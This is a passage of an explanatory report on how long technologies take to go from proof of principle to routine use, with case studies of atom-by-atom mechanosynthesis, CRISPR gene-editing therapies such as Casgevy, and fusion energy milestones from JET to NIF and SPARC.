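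Meanwhile, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, theorists who built on Drexler's ideas, were designing tools to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. They led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Almost all of its output was theoretical, and the results conflicted. In one simulation the tool failed to deposit its carbon four times out of five, but in a later, more elaborate simulation it succeeded every time.

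Moriarty's team was the only experimental group to join the Nanofactory Collaboration. It began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poor images. On silicon, an operator can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface, which gives it a fresh coating of silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to take a damaged tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team moved to silicon and used mechanical force to flip a tiny switch on its surface, but did not add any atoms. The collaboration faded in the early 2010s, and its website now describes its goal in the past tense.

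The foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed the field in the mid-2010s and found no scientific consensus on whether this kind of manufacturing was feasible even in principle, and no focused research effort towards it. Drexler blamed the slow progress on the lack of consensus. The physicist Richard Jones thought the science was inherently difficult, but also estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. Later events suggest both were partly right. Progress resumed when a company and a government paid for a large team, but the team also needed a new kind of microscope.

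### Turning the microscope upside down

The company is CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa, which is funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Its first paper on the new method, from December 2025, has 60 authors, including Freitas and Merkle.

In an ordinary STM, a sharp tip of uncertain structure moves over a flat surface. Barrera and colleagues instead moved a flat surface over sharp tips that point upwards. The flat surface is at the summit of a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating the pyramid to 1,200°C cleans the summit and leaves a flat terrace tens of nanometres across, with its atoms in a regular pattern. The tips are tall, identical molecules scattered thinly over a silicon wafer below. As the summit passes over one of these molecules, the microscope records an image of the summit. The molecules also serve as the tools for building an object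 on the summit.

Each molecule has a rigid cage, three legs that bond to the wafer, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, protected by an iodine atom. Chemists make the molecules in bulk, so their structure is known in advance. Some land in the wrong position, but the operator can avoid them because they give fainter images. The operator can also move the summit to a fresh molecule at any time and look at the same spot again, which is like changing the tip of an ordinary STM without losing track of the location.

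The first experiment removed single hydrogen atoms from the summit. The operator used a voltage to break off a molecule's iodine cap, which left its pair of carbon atoms highly reactive, and lined up the pair with a chosen hydrogen atom. The operator then set the voltage to zero and brought the two together in steps of 50 picometres until the hydrogen moved to the carbon pair. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

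### Adding carbon to silicon

The next step was to add atoms, which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They coated the silicon summit with hydrogen and removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms to expose two reactive sites. They placed an uncapped molecule under these sites and moved the summit towards it until a carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they drew the summit back, the bond between the carbon and the molecule's cage broke, and the carbon pair settled across the two sites.

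They repeated this with a new molecule each time. They placed a second carbon pair beside the first, then bonded a third pair to one of these two, making a chain of four carbon atoms. A fourth pair, bonded to the other, made a second four-atom chain. The whole sequence took place at 4 kelvin.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
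| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

At these yields, all four steps would succeed in a row about 70% of the time, if failures are independent and nobody corrects them. The fourth step has the lowest yield, but with only 32 attempts the difference could be partly chance. Crowding is still a likely cause, because the same wrong product appeared repeatedly in that step and in no other. The team suspects that the incoming carbon, or the chain it forms, sometimes bonds to the finished chain beside it. In another common failure, which occurred in 9 of 351 attempts across the four steps, the molecule pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon.

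The same method placed nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

These results answer Smalley's objection about sticky fingers for this reaction. For the molecule to release its carbon, the carbon's bond to germanium in the molecule's cage has to break before its new bond to silicon does. The team calculated that the two bonds were almost equally strong, with the germanium bond very slightly stronger, which gave no reason to expect a clean release. But in the experiment the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon.

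### Removing silicon with a redesigned tool

The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the hydrogen coating contributed. On bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or about 54%. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three arrangements. With hydrogen covering everything except two sites, the carbon has few other places to go. Without the coating, the team could not plan structures that needed more than about five operations.

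They then redesigned the molecule to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so the molecule had fewer ways to attach to the wafer. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much easier to maintain. It never left carbon behind. Even with 100 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be 3 or 4%, which would matter in a structure of thousands of atoms.

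The team used this tool to cut an L-shaped pattern at 77 kelvin, removing about ten silicon atoms. Sometimes an operation dislodged a second silicon atom and left it loose on the surface. In one such case, they saw the loose atom in the next image and removed it with another molecule. They describe this as a preliminary form of error correction.

### How far this is from routine fabrication

The 2026 experiments largely remove one old obstacle, the uncertain tip, and weaken another, since these tools release or remove atoms predictably when the site and the molecule are compatible. In 2023, Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. A four-carbon chain on silicon is a small first step towards one.

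*Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary in the cryonics publication Biostasis, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions, at least in these limited systems. Supporters of cryonics have a reason to welcome the results, since they hope such technology will one day repair frozen bodies, but the evidence supports this conclusion. It doesn't support Drexler's larger claims about speed and scale. The longest carbon chain built so far has four atoms. The work still needs a very high vacuum, and the carbon results have been obtained only at 4 kelvin. Each molecule delivers one carbon pair and is then spent, and the operator takes a new image after every approach. The method doesn't yet allow many tools to work at once.

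The work is also not yet routine because only its inventors can do it. The molecules, the silicon pyramids and the microscope are all custom-made. Blue and colleagues have filed patents, and CBN treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though it will consider reasonable requests from academics. Binnig and Rohrer had the opposite incentive in the 1980s because they needed other laboratories to copy their work. If CBN keeps its methods to itself, mechanosynthesis will probably spread more slowly than imaging did, even if the chemistry continues to go well.

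It is also unclear which experiment should count as the proof of principle. Measured from the first moved atom, the lag for construction is at least 37 years. But that experiment slid xenon across nickel, which did not demonstrate building with strong chemical bonds. For repeated, planned additions of carbon, 2026 is the better starting date. On that view, the capability lag for mechanosynthesis has only just begun, and the earlier decades were spent waiting for the first working example.

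### Placing dopant atoms for quantum devices

The method closest to routine construction uses the STM's tip for only part of the process. Electronics makers add small numbers of foreign atoms, called dopants, to silicon to change how it conducts. To place dopants individually, researchers coat silicon with hydrogen and use the tip to remove the hydrogen from chosen spots. They then let in a gas whose molecules react only with the bare silicon, so the dopants end up where the hydrogen was removed. Researchers have used this method to make transistors that work through a single atom, quantum gates (the basic operations of a quantum computer) and quantum simulators, according to Barrera and colleagues.

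This method avoids several of the obstacles. The tip never has to carry a dopant atom, so the atom cannot stick to it. The gas can fill many sites at once, and the dopants end up embedded in the silicon instead of resting on its surface. However, the method gives up some control, because the gas molecules arrive in random orientations and a dopant may end up slightly off target. By late 2025, researchers had achieved exact placement with only a few kinds of gas molecule and a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

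Dopant placement is therefore not yet routine for anyone who needs every atom exactly in place. But some quantum devices work with nearly exact placement and need only a few dopant atoms each, so their builders can tolerate a slow and expensive process, as satellite builders could afford expensive solar cells in 1958.

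## Why did CRISPR spread through laboratories quickly but reach patients slowly?

CRISPR-Cas9 is a method for cutting the DNA of living cells at a chosen place. Biologists were using it routinely within two or three years of its proof of principle, but the first approved treatment took more than eleven. As with the scanning tunnelling microscope, the same tool had an easier use and a harder one. Laboratory research was easier because researchers can discard cells in a dish when an edit fails, whereas a doctor cannot discard failed edits in a patient.

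### How Cas9 finds its target

Cas9 is a protein that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. It carries a guide made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and about 20 of the guide's letters match the target. Cas9 attaches to DNA wherever it finds a certain very short sequence. If the letters beside that sequence pair with the guide, Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA. The cell then rejoins the ends, often losing or adding a few letters, which usually disables a gene. If researchers also supply DNA with the sequence they want, the cell sometimes copies it into the gap.

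A researcher can aim CRISPR at a different gene by keeping the same protein and ordering a new guide, which is cheap and arrives within days. With the two earlier methods, zinc fingers and TALENs, the protein itself had to recognise the target, so each new target needed new proteins. A zinc finger is a small protein unit that binds about three letters of DNA. Biologists had to string several together for each side of the cut, and designs that seemed correct often failed because neighbouring fingers affect each other's binding. TALENs, which arrived around 2010, were easier to design because each unit recognises a single letter, but every new target still required building two long proteins.

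### The lag in the laboratory

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium. Biologists didn't establish until the 2000s that the repeats are part of a bacterial immune system. In June 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that Cas9, given a guide they designed, would cut DNA in a test tube wherever they chose. June 2012 is the best date for the proof of principle, because the 1987 observation didn't show how to edit DNA. In January 2013 the groups of Feng Zhang and George Church reported edits in human cells.

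By the end of 2013, other groups had used the method in mice, zebrafish, fruit flies and crop plants. Addgene, a non-profit that distributes DNA to laboratories, was already sending the components to anyone who asked. No single event marks the start of routine laboratory use, but 2014 or 2015 is a reasonable date, which gives a capability lag of two to three years.

CRISPR spread through laboratories quickly partly because its guides are cheap. Thousands of laboratories also already knew how to grow cells and put DNA into them, and many wanted to switch genes off to see what the genes did. They could tolerate a low success rate, because a biologist can treat a million cells, find the few with the right edit and grow those.

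### The lag in medicine

| Step | Date | Years after June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing in human cells | January 2013 | Less than 1 |
| Routine laboratory use | About 2014–15 | 2–3 |
| First patient given CRISPR-edited cells | October 2016 | 4 |
| First patient enrolled in the Casgevy sickle cell trial | November 2018 | 6 |
| First approval of a CRISPR treatment | November 2023 | 11 |
| First commercial infusions | 2024 | 12 |

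The 2016 patient had lung cancer and received edited immune cells in an early safety test at a hospital in Chengdu, China. The first approved treatment was Casgevy, which Vertex Pharmaceuticals and CRISPR Therapeutics developed together for two inherited blood disorders. Britain was the first country to authorise it (Pinching, 2026, *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use*).

Approval is a fair date for routine capability here because hospital teams that had no part in the invention can now obtain the treatment at a known price, although Vertex still makes every dose. The capability lag in medicine was therefore about 11 years, roughly four times the lag in the laboratory. That was still short for medicine. The first clinical results appeared in a 2021 journal issue, nine years after the test-tube experiment, while the median for well-known treatments whose claims held up was 17 years.

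### Where Casgevy's eleven years went

Sickle cell disease affects about 100,000 people in the United States, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A mutation in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, bends red blood cells into crescents that block blood vessels, causing severe pain and organ damage. Casgevy disables a stretch of DNA that normally helps to shut down fetal haemoglobin, the form that babies make before birth, and leaves the sickle cell mutation in place. Patients then make fetal haemoglobin again, and their cells no longer bend.

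Researchers identified that stretch of DNA only in 2013, so nobody could have begun developing Casgevy in its present form in 2012. About six and a half years passed between the test-tube experiment and the first enrolment in the sickle cell trial. Vertex completed its American application four years and four months after that enrolment, in April 2023, and the FDA approved the treatment eight months later. Formal review therefore took a small part of the total time, though the FDA's standards of evidence also shaped the earlier work.

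One obstacle is delivering Cas9 to enough of the right cells. For blood disorders, these are the stem cells in the bone marrow. Casgevy's developers avoided having to reach them inside the body by taking them out, editing them and putting them back. This works, but the patient first needs high-dose chemotherapy to clear the old cells from the marrow. *Exagamglogene Autotemcel for Severe Sickle Cell Disease* (Frangoul, Locatelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 42 of the 44 treated patients had severe side effects such as mouth sores and fever. The investigators attributed most of the side effects to the chemotherapy and none of the serious ones to the edited cells. One patient died of Covid-19 after the chemotherapy had damaged their lungs.

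Cas9 sometimes makes unintended edits by cutting at places that match the guide imperfectly. In a random sequence as long as the human genome, a 20-letter target with the right motif beside it would almost never occur twice by chance, but about ten other places with that motif would match at least 17 of the 20 letters. The real genome isn't random, and Cas9 ignores most near matches, so developers have to look for stray cuts experimentally. A stray cut in a dish may ruin an experiment, but in a patient it could cause cancer years later.

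Frangoul and colleagues report no unintended edits in cells from eight healthy donors and three with sickle cell disease. But eleven people carry only a little of the world's genetic variation, and a variant that the donors lacked could create a new near match. The FDA convened outside experts in October 2023 to discuss whether the evidence was sufficient, and further studies continue. The fear of cancer has some basis in other gene therapies. On the day it approved Casgevy, the FDA also approved Lyfgenia, which uses a virus to add a gene to the same kind of stem cell. Lyfgenia's label had a prominent warning that some patients had developed blood cancer.

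Each dose of Casgevy is made from the patient's own cells, so the company can't manufacture a large batch and store it. Patients in the trial had at least eight weeks of blood transfusions before doctors collected any cells. A drug then moved stem cells from the marrow into the blood, and a machine filtered them out over up to three days. The median patient needed two rounds of this, one in three needed at least three, and the most anyone needed was six.

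The trial's main measure was whether a patient went 12 months in a row without a severe pain crisis. The count started 60 days after the last transfusion, and the researchers assessed only patients they had followed for at least 16 months.

| Stage of the trial, as of June 2023 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 63 |
| Started the cell-collection process | 58 |
| Received edited cells | 44 |
| Followed for long enough to judge | 30 |
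| Free of severe crises for 12 months | 29 |

The trial had no comparison group, but its patients had averaged about four crises a year beforehand, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The FDA counted the same 29 successes, but among 31 patients with enough follow-up rather than 30. The review *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* cites a later analysis of 46 patients that put the share free of crises at 90%.

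Better tools for designing the edit would not have shortened these 16 months, and drugs discovered with AI face the same kind of wait. The trial's patients can also join a study that follows them for another 13 years. If the FDA had required those results before approval, Casgevy would still be years from the market.

### From approval to wider use

Sales of Casgevy, which was priced at $2.2 million, began slowly. *Vertex's Casgevy breaks ground with 1st commercial patient infusions* (Fierce Pharma, late 2024) reports that Vertex had set up 45 of a planned 75 treatment centres and that 40 patients had begun having their cells collected.

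Use has since grown quickly from this low base. Casgevy brought in $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). At the 2024 price, that would pay for 45 treatments. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since health systems negotiate discounts. It is still a tiny fraction of the people with the disease, although many of them are not ill enough to justify the chemotherapy. In July 2026 the FDA also extended its approval from patients aged 12 and over to those aged 2 and over (Vertex, 2026), and in November Britain extended its own to children aged 5 to 11.

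A treatment that worked inside the body would need neither cell collection nor chemotherapy. The liver is the easiest organ to reach because it readily absorbs tiny fatty particles from the blood, and these can carry the instructions for making an editing protein. Intellia Therapeutics has used this route for lonvo-z, a treatment for hereditary angioedema, which causes sudden and sometimes fatal swelling. *Lonvoguran Ziclumeran* (Cohn, Gurugama and Longhurst, 2026) reports the late-stage trial, in which 80 patients were randomly assigned to one infusion of the drug or a placebo. Those who got the drug had 87% fewer attacks.

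The FDA is due to decide by 10 March 2027 on lonvo-z, a CRISPR drug that edits genes inside the body, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside* (2026). No regulator has yet approved a drug of this kind, so we know only that the lag from the 2012 proof of principle is at least 14 years.

Some of that delay comes from safety problems that tests on cells in a dish could not have revealed. In 2024 Verve Therapeutics stopped enrolling patients in a trial of a gene-editing treatment for high cholesterol after one patient had abnormal liver tests and a low platelet count. The company suspected the fatty particles that carry the treatment into the liver, and switched to a version that uses different particles. In October 2025 Intellia paused two late-stage trials of another treatment that edits genes in the liver after a patient developed severe liver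 damage. The patient died the following month. These edits can't be undone, so companies have good reason to stop at the first sign of harm.

### A treatment made for one baby in six months

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ, with a gene-editing drug they had designed for him alone. KJ had a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to dispose of ammonia. About half of babies with this form of the disease die in early infancy, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a review of such treatments.

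The drug used *base editing*, in which a modified Cas9 carries an enzyme that changes one DNA letter to another without cutting both strands. The team had the drug ready within six months of KJ's birth, according to the review *CRISPR Technology*. That time included tests in cells, mice and monkeys. KJ received a low dose at about seven months old and a higher one a month later. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering medicine. He also had several viral infections without the dangerous rise in ammonia that such illnesses can cause, according to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*.

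The six months are better understood as the time needed to adapt a *platform*, a set of components that stays the same from one patient to the next except for the guide and sometimes the editor. The capability lag for this kind of medicine was longer. Chemists had published the type of base editor in 2017, eight years earlier, and other companies had already tested fatty particles in patients. Kiran Musunuru, one of the team's leaders, said they had been practising making personalised therapies for about two years and that each attempt was faster than the last, according to Lab Online's *World's first patient treated with personalised gene editing*.

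This result still matters to forecasters because it suggests that once a platform exists, the next treatment in the same organ can take months rather than a decade. Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas told the European Medicines Agency that the six months even included the search for unintended edits, which the team ran against KJ's own genome. But the evidence comes from a single patient, the only one the doctors had permission to treat, and the risk was easier to justify because his disease was so dangerous. A treatment for a mild condition, or for an organ that the particles don't reach, couldn't have moved so quickly.

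The next obstacle is that a company would ordinarily need a separate approval for each version of such a drug, which few could afford when a version might suit only a handful of patients. In October 2026 the FDA's draft *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* proposed letting a developer put many versions into one application if they all corrected the same gene to the same effect. According to MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, the developer would define in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide, and a new version within those limits would count as a change in manufacturing. No new clinical trial would be necessary if the existing evidence was good enough.

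Each new guide would still need its own tests for unintended edits. RAPS's *Industry wants more clarity on NGS for assessing gene therapy safety* reports that companies have asked the FDA for clearer instructions on what such data should contain. The proposal was still a draft in early December 2026, when the comment period had just ended. If the FDA adopts it, the gain will be largest for liver diseases, where the platform already works.

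### A fast case, or a late step in a longer effort?

Eleven years is quick only if we count from 2012, when Doudna and Charpentier's team showed that Cas9 could cut DNA at chosen sites in a test tube. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had done much the same in 1996 with zinc fingers joined to a DNA-cutting enzyme, 27 years before regulators approved Casgevy, the first gene-editing treatment. Doctors began the first trial of zinc-finger editing in 2009, in people with HIV, but no zinc-finger treatment had won approval by the time Casgevy did.

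Casgevy also depended on work unrelated to CRISPR. Doctors had been transplanting bone marrow for half a century and giving patients genetically altered cells since about 1990, so they already knew how to clear the marrow and collect stem cells, and what side effects to expect. Cas9 replaced one component of a procedure that was otherwise largely in place. In Gross and colleagues' sample, too, replacements took less time than entirely new products.

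CRISPR may have saved less time in developing Casgevy than its ease of use implies. Sangamo, the main zinc-finger company, developed a treatment that disabled the same stretch of DNA in the same stem cells, and tested it in patients at about the same time as Casgevy was tested. If CRISPR's convenience had mattered most, Casgevy should have been well ahead. More probably, both projects were held up until a discovery in 2013 showed where to cut. CRISPR's advantage was much greater in the laboratory, where researchers want to edit hundreds of different genes and the cost of each new target matters.

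A lag of 11 years is a sensible precedent for forecasts about a better editing tool that fits into existing transplant or liver treatments, and the lag could be much shorter if regulators accept evidence from earlier versions. The 27 years from the first zinc-finger experiment are a better guide for a kind of medicine that needs its own delivery method and safety record.

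## Why have fusion and fuel cells taken so long?

Fusion power and fuel cells both have a reputation for always being a decade or two away, but they have been delayed for different reasons. Nobody has built a fusion machine that produces more energy than it consumes, at any price. Fuel cells have worked in spacecraft since 1965, but most buyers on Earth have had a cheaper way to get the same electricity. Engineers can overcome a performance shortfall by improving the machine, but whether a technology becomes competitive also depends on rival products, which usually keep improving too.

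### The conditions for fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most reactor designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron. These products have slightly less mass than the original nuclei, and the missing mass becomes energy, as Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

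Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. In practice, this requires heating the fuel to around 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The plasma must also be dense enough for collisions to be frequent and hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release at least as much energy as the heating used.

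The British engineer John Lawson turned these requirements into a formula in 1955. Suppose each cubic metre contains *n* nuclei at temperature *T*, measured in units of energy. With their electrons, they hold 3*nT* of heat. If that heat leaks out over a typical time *τ*, the plasma loses 3*nT*/*τ* every second. Fusion replaces some of it, because the new helium nuclei stay in the plasma and warm it. They supply *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*/4, where ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily nuclei fuse at that temperature and *E* is the energy each helium nucleus carries. Leaving aside the energy lost as radiation, the plasma keeps itself hot when

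*nτ* ≥ 12*T* / (⟨*σv*⟩*E*)

The right-hand side depends only on temperature. A designer can therefore accept a lower density in exchange for a longer confinement time, or the reverse, but neither higher density nor longer confinement makes up for a plasma that is too cold. For this reason, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) warns readers to check the temperature behind any claimed record. To compare machines, physicists often multiply density, temperature and confinement time to get the *triple product*.

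The two main approaches are at opposite ends of this trade-off. A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a thin plasma. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, should hold its heat for 3.7 seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Livermore in California, uses lasers to crush a capsule of fuel the size of a peppercorn. In a successful shot, the fuel stays together for about 90 trillionths of a second, but it is more than 100 billion times as dense as ITER's plasma will be.

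The *gain*, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy that the lasers or heating systems deliver. Q = 1 is called scientific breakeven. Lawson thought a useful reactor would need a gain of 2. Q leaves out the electricity needed to run the lasers, magnets and pumps, and much of the confusion about fusion news comes from forgetting this.

### Four milestones, two of them still ahead

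| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Fusion reactions in a laboratory | 1934 |
| More fusion energy than the lasers or heaters delivered | December 2022 |
| More electricity than the whole plant consumes | Not yet |
| Reliable electricity at a known price | Not yet |

In 1934 Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Ernest Rutherford fired deuterium nuclei at more deuterium in Cambridge and produced helium-3 and tritium, an experiment listed in Los Alamos National Laboratory's timeline of fusion research. A particle accelerator can make nuclei fuse, but nearly all the particles in its beam lose their energy in the target without fusing, so the method can't generate power. A power plant needs fusion in a hot plasma, which was harder to achieve. Researchers at Los Alamos had done it by about 1960.

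In January 1958, British scientists at Harwell thought they had achieved thermonuclear fusion when they announced results from ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that squeezed plasma with an electric current. ITER's *Sixty years ago* describes the excitement in the press, including a Le Monde report that called ZETA a first step in harnessing thermonuclear energy. Within months, the Harwell team found that most of ZETA's neutrons came from a small number of nuclei accelerated by instabilities, not from a uniformly hot plasma. Wurzel and Hsu put ZETA's temperature at about a million degrees, roughly a hundredth of what a reactor needs.

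In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that electrons in their T-3 tokamak had reached more than ten million degrees. A British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the result the next year, and laboratories around the world then built tokamaks. According to figures Wurzel and Hsu collected, the best triple product in a tokamak rose about 40,000-fold between T-3 and the mid-1990s.

In October 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Oxfordshire, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63. No tokamak has beaten that gain since. JET released more energy in 2021 and 2023 (59 and 69 megajoules), but its gain was below 0.4 because the team was testing long pulses for ITER, not trying for a record gain. The tokamak record for the triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) also dates from the 1990s. A forecaster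 who had extrapolated the trend in 1997 would have expected breakeven within a few years.

NIF reached breakeven first, using laser fusion. On 5 December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a small metal cylinder holding the fuel capsule, and the fuel released about 3.15 megajoules, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). The gain was about 1.5.

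Even this date depends on where one measures the energy going in. The cylinder converts the laser light to X-rays, and only about 250 kilojoules reached the capsule, so the gain measured there was above 10. The fuel itself absorbs even less. NIF researchers reported that two shots in 2013 released more energy than the fuel had absorbed, although this was only about 1% of the laser energy. The 2022 date is better because producing the fusion energy requires the whole laser pulse.

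NIF has since repeated the result. By April 2025 eight shots had passed breakeven, and the best of them released 8.6 megajoules, for a gain of just over 4. In June 2025 a team led from Los Alamos reached 2.4 megajoules using a modified target with windows in its cylinder (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach*, 2025). The 8.6-megajoule record still stood in March 2026 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

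NIF is not yet dependable even as an experiment. The facility's director, Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that debris had damaged the optics and that operators had temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. All but one of the breakeven shots had used more. An upgrade due to begin operating in 2032, if Congress funds it, should raise the yield above 30 megajoules.

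### How far a gain of 4 is from a power plant

Firing NIF's lasers takes about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid. The record shot therefore released about 3% as much energy as the facility drew, and released it as heat and fast neutrons, not as electricity. Mark Herrmann, who ran the weapons physics programme at Livermore, said on the panel transcribed by Rev (2022) that NIF's designers had built the laser to deliver as much energy as possible, not to be efficient. NIF's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions.

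The gain that a laser plant needs follows from two efficiencies. The plant breaks even on electricity when

Q × (efficiency of the laser) × (efficiency of the turbines) = 1

NIF's laser turns about 0.7% of its electricity into light on the target. If turbines turned 40% of the fusion heat into electricity, a plant with NIF's laser would need a gain of about 370 just to power itself. With a modern laser that is 10% efficient, it would need a gain of 25. At a gain of 100, the plant with the modern laser would use a quarter of its output to run the laser and could sell most of the rest. Popular Science's *How a US lab created energy with fusion—again* gives roughly 100 as the gain needed for a viable power plant.

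So laser fusion needs another factor of about 25 in gain and a much more efficient laser. It also has to work continuously. NIF fires a few hundred shots a year at most, with carefully inspected capsules, while most designs for a laser power plant call for several shots a second. Each capsule would have to cost well under a dollar to leave any profit, because each shot would yield only a few dollars' worth of electricity. Physics Today also lists the need to breed tritium, which barely exists in nature and decays with a half-life of about 12 years. A plant would have to do this by surrounding the reaction with lithium, and nobody has done it at the scale a power station requires.

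Tokamaks don't need lasers or capsules, but they still need tritium, and they have other problems, such as walls that must survive years of neutron bombardment. In their earlier survey, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), Wurzel and Hsu make the general point that Lawson's criterion is only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion design becomes commercially viable.

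### Promised dates and what happened

| Promise | Promised date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled release of fusion energy (physicist Homi Bhabha, 1955) | About 1975 | First shot above breakeven in 2022 |
| Ignition at NIF | 2012 | December 2022 |
| First plasma in ITER (2006 plan) | 2016 | Research now due to start in 2034 |
| SPARC, a private tokamak (2021 plan) | 2025 | Still unfinished in August 2026 |

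Bhabha was guessing about a field only a few years old. NIF's target is more informative, because by then the physicists had decades of data, detailed simulations and a finished machine. They expected ignition within three years of NIF's opening in 2009, but it took thirteen. In 2016, only six years before NIF reached ignition, the government agency that funds it doubted in a report that it ever would.

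The error at NIF came from the physics. In the early 1960s John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who first proposed laser fusion there, estimated that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough, according to the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, at the Council on Foreign Relations event. The successful shot needed about 2 million. Nuckolls used a one-dimensional model, in which the capsule shrinks evenly from all sides. In a real capsule, tiny defects in the shell grow as it implodes and cool the fuel by mixing shell material into it. Livermore's researchers couldn't see some of the defects that mattered until they improved their measurements, shortly before the 2022 success.

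ITER's delays have more to do with construction. Seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States, make parts of a machine nobody has built before, and some of those parts arrived with defects that needed repair. Large machines also slow learning. Fusion researchers designed ITER partly to test how a plasma behaves when its own fusion reactions supply most of the heat, and if the results are disappointing, they can't quickly build another machine.

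### ITER and the private companies in late 2026

ITER has kept to its revised schedule so far. The sixth of its nine core modules went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and workers installed the seventh in late November 2026. The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, as Luo (2026) reported in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, and workers will then weld the sections of the vacuum vessel into a closed ring. Wurzel and Hsu list 2039 for the experiments that should bring ITER to full performance. Its designers are aiming for a gain of 10 but never planned for it to generate electricity.

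SPARC may get there much sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, is building this tokamak with a newer kind of superconducting magnet that produces a stronger field. Fusion power rises steeply with field strength, so SPARC can be far smaller than ITER. The company says it had raised $4 billion by July 2026 (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). In August its chief executive described SPARC as about 80% complete, as Trabish (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*.

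*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) presents the company's case that SPARC will start operating within months and then work up gradually to breakeven. The design aims for a gain above 10, well above the 1 needed for breakeven. Outside experts had worried mainly about whether CFS could make the magnets. The company tested a large prototype in 2021, and by August 2026 it had tested 13 of the production magnets, which performed almost identically.

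Shankland works for the company, but the argument is sound within its limits. SPARC relies on the same kind of plasma that many tokamaks have produced, and the new component has passed its tests. SPARC seems more likely than not to achieve a gain above 1 in the next few years. But the experiment produces no electricity, and the company still has to solve the problems of tritium and wall damage for its planned power plant, ARC. The company has applied to connect ARC to the American grid in the 2030s, according to August (2026), in *Less Than 10 Years?*.

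Most other companies are much further from breakeven than their announcements imply. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced that it had heated a plasma past 1 kiloelectronvolt, or about 12 million degrees, which it called a world first. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) cautions that the news doesn't mean a power plant is only a few years away. General Fusion compresses plasma mechanically, and in a 2018 test this barely warmed it, so the new temperature is a real improvement for the method. But JET's fuel was more than twenty times as hot in 1997.

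In August 2026 the company Fuse reported producing 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot, the most by any commercial fusion company (Proctor, 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases one neutron and about 2.8 trillionths of a joule, so the shot released less than 4 joules. NIF's record was 8.6 million joules. Pacific Fusion, which plans to compress fuel with pulses of electric current, broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico the same month, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

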